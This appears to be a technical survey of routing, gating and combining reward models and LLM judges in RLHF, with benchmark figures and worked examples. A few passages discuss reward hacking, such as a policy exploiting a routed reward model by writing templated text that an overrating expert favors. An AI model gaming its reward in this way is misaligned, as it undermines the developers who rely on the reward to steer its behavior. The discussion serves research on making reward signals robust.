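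Training has two stages. The first fits the 19 scores to ratings on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. The second freezes the scores too and trains only the gate, using pairs of a preferred response w and a rejected response l to the same prompt x. It minimizes −log σ(β·[R(x,w) − R(x,l)]), where β is a learned scale. The gate gets no domain labels and learns from these pairs which weights favor the preferred response.

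On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. Its reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and its hard chat score from 65.1 to 76.8, while its ordinary chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. These results can't show how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM also added the 19 rating scales and more training data, and the comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights.

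The gate was meant to make the reward easier to interpret, and a developer can read off its weights for any one prompt. Describing the model as a whole is harder. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a toolkit for inspecting reward models, explains that no single direction in the network's features captures what ArmoRM rewards, because the direction changes with the prompt.

### Soft weights and hard choices

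ArmoRM's gate is soft, so every score counts in proportion to its weight. RODOS and the router of Wu and Lu make a hard choice and run only one evaluator. Soft weighting adds almost no computation for ArmoRM because one pass through the network yields all 19 scores, but with separate evaluators it requires running each one. The jury of Li and colleagues combines the two approaches by taking a weighted average over a few selected judges. Soft weights don't have to depend on the input. The reward model in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) can average an overall score with several attribute scores in the same way for every prompt.

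A weighted sum of the evaluators' scores and a hard choice of the highest-weighted evaluator can give different verdicts even when the gate's weights are the same. Suppose a gate puts 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, and response A beats response B by 2 points on safety but loses by 5 on helpfulness. The weighted sum of these differences is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, so B wins. A hard choice would use only the safety score and pick A.

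*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) avoids this sensitivity to scale by mixing probabilities instead of scores. The probability that A is better is σ(2) = 0.88 under the safety score and σ(−5) = 0.01 under the helpfulness score. The mixture is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.62, so A wins. Each score can contribute at most its weight to the result, however large the score difference.

Soft and hard routers also need different training. Ordinary preference pairs can train a soft router's gate directly, because a small change in an evaluator's weight slightly changes the reward. A hard router switches abruptly from one evaluator to another, which leaves no useful gradient for training. Wu and Lu therefore train their router on labels that record which reward models were right instead.

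### How Wu and Lu train their offline router

Their full system, BayesianRouter, combines an offline router with an online one. Training the offline router starts with 50,402 human-labeled preference pairs from two datasets, HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench. Wu and Lu run all four reward models on every pair and record δ = 1 if a model prefers the response the human chose and δ = 0 otherwise. This produces 201,608 labels.

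The router then needs a numerical description of each pair. The 135-million-parameter encoder turns the prompt and first response into a list of numbers e, and the prompt and second response into a list e′. The router combines them as

h = MLP( [ e + e′ ; |e − e′| ] )

where MLP is a one-layer network and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. The sum reflects what the responses contain between them, and the absolute difference reflects how far apart they are. Swapping the responses leaves h unchanged. The order of the responses therefore can't affect the choice of evaluator. It also means that the router can't judge the pair itself, since nothing in h shows which response is which.

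Each reward model n has a learned vector Eₙ, and its ability score on the pair is the inner product sₙ = ⟨h, Eₙ⟩. The router picks the reward model with the highest score. The Bradley–Terry head, named after a statistical model of paired contests, trains these scores on disagreements. Wherever model n was right and model m was wrong, it adds a term to the loss

L_BT = average of −log σ(sₙ − sₘ)

This is the loss that trains an ordinary reward model, except that the evaluators compete instead of the responses.

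Pairs that all four models judge correctly, or all four misjudge, contribute nothing to L_BT. To learn from them as well, Wu and Lu add an auxiliary head, with a second vector for each model, that predicts separately whether each one is right. Its loss, L_CLS, is −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened, averaged over all the labels. The combined loss is

L = L_BT + 0.2 · L_CLS

Training updates the encoder, the one-layer network and both sets of vectors together, over two passes through the data. The auxiliary head can therefore improve h even though the evaluator is chosen using only the ability scores. Removing the auxiliary head lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

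Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One response is just "1932", which is correct, and the other is a polished paragraph that gives the year as 1923. The human annotator prefers the first.

| Reward model | Agrees with the label (δ) | Ability score | Predicted chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0.43 |

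With these scores, the router would wrongly choose B. The pair yields four comparisons: A over B, A over D, C over B, and C over D. Their losses are 0.91, 0.24, 1.39 and 0.44, averaging 0.745. The two largest losses both involve B, the overrated model. The auxiliary losses average 0.610, so the combined loss is 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.610 = 0.867.

If training changed the ability scores directly, one gradient step of size 1 on L_BT would change them to 1.00 for A, 0.86 for B, 0.38 for C and −0.64 for D, and the router would then choose A. Training actually updates the vectors and the encoder, so the scores on similar pairs change too. By the end of training, the router picked a correct reward model on 90% of familiar test pairs.

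### What agreement labels can teach

The labels record whether a reward model agreed with the annotator, who may be wrong. If the annotator had preferred the polished paragraph, the same training would have raised B and D. Enough labels like that would teach the router to send factual questions to reward models that share the annotator's taste in style.

The labels are also noisy. A reward model that barely preferred the right response gets the same δ as one that was confident, so a lucky guess counts as competence. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in judges: removing the list of valid scores from the grading instructions changed whether Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human score on 56 of 495 items (11%). They regard this as robust, and it may be for a jury, but a router can't predict such changes from the input. This noise averages out over many pairs, but consistent errors don't. For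 example, if a reward model had seen some of the 50,402 pairs in its own training, it would look more reliable on them than it will be on new ones.

The Bradley–Terry head learns only relative ability. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave its loss unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean that a reward model is likely to be right. If all four misjudge a pair, the router still picks one of them. The auxiliary head estimates absolute reliability, much as the predictors in Jury-on-Demand do, but Wu and Lu don't use it to skip doubtful pairs. Skipping them might be worth trying, because in tests by Li and colleagues, the predicted reliability of the selected judges tended to be lower when the jury failed.

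### Prompt alone or prompt and responses

Suppose that for the earlier question about a painkiller's maximum dose, 60% of the response pairs a policy writes differ in their facts and 40% differ in whether they refuse. Evaluator F is right on 95% of the factual pairs and 60% of the refusal pairs, while evaluator S is right on 65% of the factual pairs and 95% of the refusal pairs. A router that sees only the prompt does best by always choosing F, which gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81% accuracy. A router that reads the responses and always identifies the type of difference would reach 95%. It would still be more accurate than the prompt-only router unless it misidentified the type on more than about 44% of pairs.

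Wu and Lu don't measure this advantage in their experiments. They never run their router without the responses, and LASeR, the prompt-only system they compare it with, also differs from their router in choosing once per batch and starting without offline training.

Reading only the prompt takes less compute, since ArmoRM's gate reuses the network's pass over the prompt and LASeR reuses the policy's encoding of it. It also guarantees that both responses to a prompt get the same weights. A gate that reads each response separately can weight them differently, so a response might win only because the gate gave more weight to its strengths. Wu and Lu avoid this problem by choosing one evaluator for the whole pair.

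The policy can also influence any router that reads its responses. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, describe this risk for a reward model whose internal router sends each token to a few of seven experts. If one expert overrates a feature such as templated phrases, the policy can earn a high score by writing text that the router sends to that expert. They avoid this by averaging the experts' weights into one ordinary model before training the policy, which leaves no router to exploit.

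Their evidence for the remedy is mixed. They used a larger reward model to check whether the policies were really improving. With four experts active per token, the policy trained with the merged model reached higher scores sooner and then held them fairly steady. With six, it reached a higher peak but then declined, while the policy trained with the routed model generally kept improving. The reward models had only 1.1 billion parameters, and the merged six-expert version was right on only 58% to 61% of test pairs, so stronger models may behave differently.

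### Gates tested on unfamiliar data

Li and colleagues tested their reliability predictors on data sources that they had left out of training. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores:

| Task and held-out source | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers: ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers: HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
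| Relevance of answers: MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Groundedness of summaries: DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Groundedness of summaries: SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Groundedness of summaries: TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Groundedness of summaries: UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The adaptive jury beat both alternatives on six of the seven sources, but its lead over the best single judge on those six was only 0.01 to 0.03. The shift was also mild, because the predictors had already trained on the same task with other sources.

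In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) tested a gate that reads both the prompt and the response, then weights three ways of turning the response's token features into a score: using the last token, averaging all the tokens, or taking an average that favors informative tokens. They trained the model on HelpSteer3 and tested it on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the gated version scored 70.8% on RM-Bench and 66.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 69.5% and 65.1% for the informative-token average alone. They didn't try a fixed mixture of all three, so some of this small gain may come from mixing and not from the gate.

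The gate's weights are a poor guide to which method is best. On safety prompts, the gate gave more weight to the plain average, even though that method scored worst on safety when used alone (77.0%, against 84.7% for the last token). A method trained with others may become good at different inputs than it would if trained alone.

MiCRo was tested on a larger shift. Shen and colleagues put several scoring heads on a frozen reward model, and each head learned its own preferences from ordinary preference pairs, without labels for individual qualities. They trained it on HelpSteer2, whose ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and tested it on RPR, which covers nine other qualities, including humor and scientific rigor. The gated mixture was right on 81.3% of pairs, against 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights and 77.5% for a single head. With a larger training set, the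 figures were about 81%, 79% and 80%.

In these tests, the gate had help from 50 extra training examples for each quality and from a written criterion that came with every RPR prompt, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. Shen and colleagues prove in the same paper that when groups of people have different preferences, a single reward model keeps some error however much data it gets. The proof relies only on the model giving one probability per pair, so the same limit holds for a gated mixture that reads the same text. Only further information about what the user wants, such as the written criterion, can remove that limit.

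Even with that information, choosing among the heads proved harder than training good ones. When Shen and colleagues trained and tested on RPR itself, the best of ten heads for each quality, picked in hindsight, averaged 92%, while the gated mixture scored 82%. On creativity, one of the ten heads was right on 90% of the 72 test pairs, but the gated mixture scored 63%, below the 68% of a single head with no gate. Tripling the gate's training examples raised the mixture's score only to 67%.

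## Keeping a general evaluator and adding others when needed

If a router assigns each input to a single specialist and chooses badly, nothing later in the training step corrects the score. For an input from a new domain, there may be no good specialist to choose. A more cautious design keeps one broadly capable evaluator as the default and calls others only when needed. This design assumes that a strong general judge will cope with domains nobody planned for, and that a bad evaluator does less harm when several score the same input.

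### How far one general judge can go

Specialists often judge well outside their own domain, which weakens the case for routing by domain. Su and colleagues tested their math, code and safety judges on all three parts of RewardBench. The safety judge scored 93.8% on code, slightly above the code judge's 93.4%, and math training alone raised code accuracy from 86.8% to 91.6%. Safety accuracy, however, fell from 71.9% to 68.9% after math training and to 68.0% after code training, while safety training raised it to 82.2%. On this benchmark, a general judge plus a safety specialist would capture most of the possible gain from routing among the three.

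Broad training data can produce a strong judge, although the base model matters at least as much. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, Salesforce, 2025) describes FARE, a family of judges trained on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of evaluation, including comparing two responses, finding the faulty step in a solution and checking an answer against a reference. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% on JudgeBench and 90.5% on RM-Bench, while J1-70B, a larger judge with narrower training, scored 60.0% and 82.7%. But FARE's base model, gpt-oss-20B, already scored 59.4% and 89.9%, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model given a judging prompt, scored 84.9% and 93.8%. *JudgePanel* (2026) also reports that models trained specifically as judges don't consistently beat general-purpose ones. The best general evaluator available may therefore be the strongest general-purpose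 model a developer can afford to run.

Training one judge on many tasks seems to reduce its accuracy very little. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained an image judge on six tasks, such as spotting unsafe pictures and checking whether a picture matches a text. Its F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, averaged 79.7, against 79.9 for six separate judges that were each trained the same way on one task. They then asked the judge, which had only seen single images, to pick the safer of two. It scored 82.2, up from 73.1 for the untrained model, while a judge trained to imitate correct labels on the same six tasks fell to 49.4. This is good evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation, but little evidence on whether training on more tasks helps with a new format, because the comparison leaves out the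 single-task judges.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found almost the reverse for a different distribution shift. Nearly all the judges lost accuracy on questions absent from their training data, and those trained by imitation usually lost the least. A general evaluator also has a training distribution, and training it on broad data only makes inputs less likely to fall outside that distribution.

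Training with a general evaluator may even improve skills that seem to need a verifier. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a small model trained on chat prompts with a reward model. On math and code tests, the small model nearly matched one trained on math problems with a verifier. But the chat prompts suited the reward model, so this doesn't mean a reward model could replace the verifier on the math problems.

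### Escalating uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A strong LLM judge is slow because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore routes between two evaluators. It uses a fast reward model by default and calls DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, only when the reward model is uncertain.

The reward model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 human-labeled pairs. It reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs a number g, the log-odds that the first response is better. It can be unsure for two reasons. People may be split on the pair, in which case g is near zero and a better judge has little to add. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, so that g is a guess whatever its size. Xu and colleagues want to escalate only in the second case, so they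 measure it separately, with a method called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. The network turns each pair into a list of features φ. After training, one more pass over the data produces a matrix Σ that records how well the training pairs covered each direction in feature space. The uncertainty is

u = √( 1 + λ · φᵀΣφ )

where λ is a scaling constant. Σ is small in directions that many training pairs share, so u stays close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unusual ones. Computing u takes a single pass through one network, whereas an ensemble would need several.

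If u is at or below a threshold, the reward difference between the two responses is g/u. Above the threshold, the judge's verdict determines the difference instead. A win counts as the log-odds of a probability near 1, a loss as the log-odds of a probability near 0, and a tie as zero. The policy generates four responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm gives each response an advantage equal to its average reward difference from the other three. A positive advantage makes the response more likely.

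Suppose the reward model scores response A above three others by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A's advantage is the mean of these, 0.5. Now suppose the third comparison is above the threshold and the judge picks the other response. If a loss is treated as a 5% probability that A is better, the 0.2 becomes log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, the advantage becomes −0.55, and the update makes A less likely. The judge's one verdict outweighs the other two comparisons, which is reasonable if the judge is reliable, but a mistaken verdict would have the same effect.

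The table shows accuracy (in %) as the judge takes over more pairs. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator detects small content errors despite differences in style.

| Test | Pairs chosen by | None | About 10% | About 25% | About 43% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Uncertainty | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | Chance | 87.3 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | Uncertainty | 68.0 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
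| RM-Bench | Chance | 68.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | Uncertainty | 44.9 | 49.2 | 56.9 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | Chance | 44.9 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 59.1 | 78.9 |

On RM-Bench, escalating the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge captured 69% of the gain from escalating all of them, while escalating a random 44% captured 45%. Combining the reward model with the judge sometimes beat the judge alone, as on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, where the combination reached 98.3% and the judge 95.5%. Escalating by uncertainty reduces time less than it reduces calls, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. Evaluating RM-Bench took 3,007 seconds when the uncertain 44% were escalated, 2,615 with a random 44% and 5,642 with every pair.

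Gains in the trained policy were modest. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts. With the reward model alone, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 24.5% to 28.1%. Escalating 6.6% of the pairs to the judge based on uncertainty (7,668 calls) raised it to 28.9%, and escalating 18.3% (21,363 calls) raised it to 29.8%. Escalating a random 17.5% gave 28.5%. Chance could account for some of these differences, and on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, the best random run tied the best uncertainty-based one. They didn't train a policy with the judge on every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain they achieved by escalating about 18% of the pairs.

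### When the reward model is confidently wrong

Escalation can't correct the reward model's errors on pairs it doesn't escalate. RM-Bench's hard pairs set a plainly written correct response against a more polished wrong one. The reward model alone is right on 44.9% of them, worse than chance, so style is misleading it. With 44% of all pairs escalated to the judge, accuracy on the hard ones was still 13.6 points below the judge's. That whole gap comes from pairs whose uncertainty was below the threshold, so on at least 13.6% of the hard pairs the reward model was confident and wrong where the judge would have been right.

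Escalating pairs by uncertainty also helped little on the safety part of RewardBench. Escalating 42.5% of all pairs raised safety accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, about the gain expected from choosing pairs at random.

These failures make sense because u measures distance from the training data, not the probability of a mistake. If longer, better-formatted responses usually won in the training data, a polished wrong answer resembles that data, and the reward model picks it with a low u. A question from an unfamiliar field can also resemble the training data if its wording and layout are ordinary. The uncertainty score is still informative overall, since it was higher on both benchmarks than on the reward model's training data, and accuracy fell as it rose.

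Using the reward itself to measure confidence would probably be worse. Process reward models estimate, from a partial solution, how likely the final answer is to be correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) shows that they consistently overestimate the chance of success unless calibrated, and that the error is larger on harder competition problems and on solutions by weaker models. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also finds a bias toward high estimates, which is stronger on unfamiliar problems. A router that treated a high estimate as a sign of confidence would tend to escalate too few of these inputs.

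*Trust or Escalate* (2024) presents a cascade that starts with a cheap judge, moves to a stronger one when confidence is low, and guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people. It was often more precise than the strongest judge alone. But such guarantees depend on labeled examples and normally hold only for new inputs that resemble them.

A simpler safeguard is to send the judge a small random sample of the confident pairs too. The training run described above had about 117,000 pairs. A 1% sample would take about 1,170 calls, enough to estimate a 10% disagreement rate to within two percentage points. This wouldn't correct confident mistakes outside the sample, but a developer could use the estimate to decide whether to lower the threshold.

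### What a vote protects against

A vote needs no router and no estimate of uncertainty. Take the earlier example, in which the right specialist judges 92% of inputs correctly and a wrong one 65%. If the right specialist votes with two wrong ones and their errors are independent, the majority is correct with probability

0.92 × (1 − 0.35²) + 0.08 × 0.65² = 0.84

A router would have to misroute 29% of inputs to do as badly as the vote. The vote doesn't require knowing the domain, but it takes three calls per input, and the two non-specialists sometimes outvote the specialist.

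Real judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, which test short inferences and come with 100 human answers per question. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

n = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · φ )

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2 votes. With that correlation, adding judges could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Judges from different companies had errors almost as correlated as those from the same company, so buying from several vendors doesn't solve the problem.

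The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions in that dataset, and the best single judge, chosen in hindsight, was right on 71.8%. On the other two datasets and on RewardBench, the vote trailed the best judge by 2.5 to 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the vote's accuracy on the first dataset only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

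The best judge in hindsight is a harsh standard, however, because it was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, 4.5 points below the vote. Voting protected against choosing a poor judge, though it couldn't improve on a good one. All nine were general models answering the same prompt. Specialists with different training data may make more varied mistakes, but Kohli leaves that question open.

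A vote usually requires one call per evaluator. In the jury of Li and colleagues, accuracy peaked with about five to eight of the ten judges, so even a selective jury needs several calls. An ensemble that shares most of its network can avoid this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten scoring heads to one 2-billion-parameter model and gets ten scores from a single pass. But the heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

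### Using disagreement in training

Evaluators that give scores can be combined in subtler ways than by voting. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three common rules: use the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 6, 6 and 6, and response B scores of 9, 8 and 2. B wins under the first rule because its mean is 6.3, but A wins under the second because B's lowest score is 2. A also wins under the third rule if the multiple is a tenth, since B's score drops to 5.4 and A's stays at 6.

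The cautious rules make reward hacking harder, because exploiting one evaluator is no longer enough. If the 2 came from a safety model that detected a real danger, the rules also gave the right answer. But they can discount a specialist's correct score. When only one reward model gives the better proof a high score, that score increases the variance without raising the minimum.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) use both weighting and filtering to train a policy. Two judges rate each response from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The probabilities that a judge assigns to the five digits give an expected rating and a variance, and the judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.5 and the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67. When the two ratings are too far apart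 (more than 1.2 points in the medical experiments), the response receives the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so it has no influence on the update.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the policy scored 0.339 with the single judge that proved best in hindsight and 0.330 with a weighted pair of judges. Adding the filter to the weighted pair raised the score to 0.364. With a plain average of a different pair, the policy scored 0.307 without the filter and 0.347 with it. On science questions, the full method led by 0.412 to 0.406, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

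The filter may be less dependable than these scores suggest. On a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench, dropping 5% of the responses during training raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. Swings this large from such small changes suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, perhaps by more than the 0.025 gain over the best single judge.

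Filtering also discards the inputs on which evaluators disagree, which are the only ones where the choice of evaluator matters. A good router or a stronger judge could settle these disagreements, but the policy learns nothing from discarded inputs. Discarding them is sensible if neither judge deserves trust, but it wastes useful training data if one of them is a specialist and is right. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could discard cases in which a single judge correctly flags a safety problem.

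### Copies, complements and specialists

Between one judge and all of them lies the question of which extra judge is worth a call. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, answer it with an audit set, a sample of inputs with trusted labels on which they run every candidate. For a given panel, they group the inputs by the judges' pattern of verdicts and predict the average label within each group. The panel's risk is the mean squared error of those predictions on held-out inputs. The value of another judge j depends on the panel S that is already in place:

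gain(j | S) = risk(S) − risk(S with j)

A judge is a *complement* if its gain is above a threshold across all inputs. It is a *specialist* if its gain is above the threshold on a slice, which is a group of inputs the developer declared in advance, such as suspected jailbreaks. It is a *copy* if its gain is above the threshold neither across all inputs nor on any slice. A judge can be both a complement and a specialist, and its role can change when another judge joins the panel.

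Suppose the first judge approves half of the responses, of which 80% are good, and rejects the other half, of which 20% are good. The risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A second judge that always gives the same verdicts is a copy, with zero gain, because it leaves the groups unchanged. A third judge splits the approved half into equal groups that are 95% and 65% good, and the rejected half into equal groups that are 5% and 35% good. This lowers the risk to 0.1375. The gain of 0.0225 is well above the threshold of 0.005 used in the main experiments, so this judge is a complement. If it separated the responses this well only on jailbreaks, and those were 10% of the inputs, its overall gain would be 0.00225, which is below the threshold. It would then be a specialist, worth calling only on jailbreaks.

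The method starts with an empty panel and, at each step, adds the judge with the largest gain after subtracting a penalty for its cost. It stops when no remaining judge's gain exceeds the threshold. It then runs the same search within each slice, keeping the general panel fixed. Because it adds one judge at a time, it can miss two judges that are useful only together. Zhu and colleagues found such pairs in three of ten random data splits on a jailbreak test and in none on LLMBar.

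LLMBar contains comparisons in which the worse response is often superficially attractive. There the selected panel was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.46 calls. The best single judge, chosen in advance on validation data, reached 68.2%, and all seven judges together 66.9%. The table gives the risk on four tests, where lower is better:

| Test | Best single judge, chosen in advance | All seven, best combination | Selected panel | Calls by the selected panel |
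|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.218 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 3.46 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.109 | 2.29 |
| RewardBench | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 1.80 |
| Arena100K | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.232 | 1.00 |

On Arena100K, a set of general preference comparisons, one judge was enough, and even the best combination of all seven barely reduced the risk. On RewardBench, calling all seven cut the risk by about a third compared with the selected panel. When a verifier could determine the answer, as unit tests did on simple coding problems, the method called no further evaluators.

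The 66.9% for all seven on LLMBar is a poor measure of what seven judges can do, because seven two-way verdicts can form 128 patterns and a few hundred labeled examples are too few to estimate an average for each. A simple weighted combination of the same verdicts had the lowest risk in the LLMBar row. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), a companion paper, compares the two approaches across four datasets and several labeling budgets, and the simpler combinations had the lower error in 16 of 20 cases.

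The specialists also probably don't explain the panel's success on LLMBar. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.020 cut the average number of calls to 2.00, yet accuracy rose slightly, to 74.4%. Two well-chosen general judges may have been enough for the task.

A policy that calls specialists must also identify an input's slice before calling them. It can use metadata, a classifier's output or the verdicts of judges already called, but not human labels. The routes on LLMBar rely on metadata describing how the benchmark's creators built each comparison, which newly generated responses don't have. The route on JailbreakBench is more realistic because it uses the output of a GPT-4 classifier, although running that classifier on new inputs would add to the cost.

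The plan is fitted to one audited distribution, and its choice of calls is unstable even there. With half the audit labels on LLMBar, the risk stayed about the same (0.190 against 0.188), but only about a quarter of the calls in either the new plan or the original appeared in both. When Zhu and colleagues changed the mix of slices, a plan built mostly on adversarial comparisons carried over well to mostly natural ones, but they advise against relying on a plan built mostly on natural comparisons for adversarial ones. A new domain would be a harder test, because a judge that seemed to duplicate another on the audited inputs might be the only one that is right on the new ones, and a fixed plan would never call it.

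## How a routing error becomes trained behavior

A misrouted input changes the policy only through a chain of steps. The router picks an unsuitable evaluator, the evaluator gives a wrong score, the training algorithm turns that score into an update, and many such updates change how the policy answers. The chain can break at any step. An unsuitable evaluator still scores many inputs correctly, and later updates on similar prompts can undo a wrong update. The break-even condition for misrouting doesn't account for updates being undone, because it counts errors regardless of which prompts they occur on.

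### The same 10% of errors, scattered or concentrated

Take an evaluator that gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0, and suppose that chance flips each reward with probability ε, whatever the response says. The average reward for a response is then

(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·r

Policy-gradient training multiplies each reward by ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that makes the response more likely, and averages over the policy's responses. A constant reward contributes nothing to this average, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and can't all rise together. The ε therefore drops out, leaving

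expected gradient with flips = (1 − 2ε) · gradient without flips

At ε = 0.1, the gradient is scaled by a factor of 0.8 but keeps its direction, so the policy needs roughly 1.25 times as many steps to get equally far. If the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong responses (the false positive rate, FPR) differs from the rate at which it rejects right ones (the false negative rate, FNR), the factor becomes J = 1 − FPR − FNR. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy learns when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and unlearns when J is negative.

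Now suppose that 10% of the training prompts are tax questions. The router sends all of them to an evaluator that rewards confident answers and grades every one backwards, while every other prompt is graded correctly. The overall error rate is still 10%, but J is −1 on the tax questions and 1 elsewhere, so the gradient on tax questions has its full magnitude but points in the wrong direction.

The best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/τ), so we can calculate the final odds of a right answer in each case. Suppose the policy starts out right half the time on every prompt and τ = 0.5. With correct rewards, the odds rise from 1 to e² = 7.4, which is 88% accuracy. With random flips, the average reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the odds reach only e^1.6 = 5.0.

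| | Errors scattered at random | Errors all on tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewards overall | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient factor on tax questions | 0.8 | −1 |
| Gradient factor on other prompts | 0.8 | 1 |
| Final accuracy on tax questions | 83% | 12% |
| Final accuracy on other prompts | 83% | 88% |
| Final accuracy overall | 83% | 80% |

A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see a difference of less than three points between a mild slowdown and a policy that gives wrong tax advice seven times out of eight.

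Random label errors slow DPO down in a similar way, but they also stop it early. Let u be β times the bracket in the DPO loss, so that u grows as the policy comes to favor the right response. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, the average push toward the right response is proportional to 1 − ε − σ(u). At the start, u = 0 and the push is (1 − 2ε)/2, which is the same factor as before. The push reaches zero when σ(u) = 1 − ε, which for 10% errors means u = log 9, or about 2.2. If the labels on tax questions are always reversed, DPO trains steadily toward the wrong answers there.

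The tax example makes the extreme assumption that the evaluator is always wrong. A specialist that is right on 65% of foreign inputs, with random errors, would give a factor of 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and the policy would still learn in the right direction. Learning reverses only if accuracy is below one half, as it was for the reward model that deferred to DeepSeek-R1, which was right on only 44.9% of RM-Bench's hard pairs when used alone. The example also treats each kind of prompt as if it had its own policy. A real network shares weights across prompts, so good behavior learned on other prompts may carry over to tax questions, and bad behavior learned on tax questions may spread to other prompts.

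An offline router's errors are closer to the concentrated case. The router is a fixed function of its input, so it sends similar inputs to the same evaluator, and its mistakes recur instead of averaging out.

### What happens when researchers train with faulty evaluators

The following experiments show how wrong scores affect a policy. None of them uses a router, so their results apply to routing errors only to the extent that those errors produce similar scores.

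Random errors do relatively little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP's short programming problems. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When they inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen 10% of groups, the best validation score was 0.891, compared with 0.900 with correct results. At 20%, the average score late in training was within a point of the score with correct results, though the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points.

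The effect of random errors also depended on how they were arranged. Inverting the results of 10% of individual responses, instead of whole groups, lowered the best score to 0.864, although the error rate and average reward were the same. This is because inverting a whole group reverses every comparison in it, so at error rate ε the average over many groups is exactly 1 − 2ε times the clean signal. Inverting a single response changes its rank and the group's standard deviation, so this formula no longer holds exactly. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, makes the formula even less accurate. Most of these comparisons include only one or two runs with individual flips.

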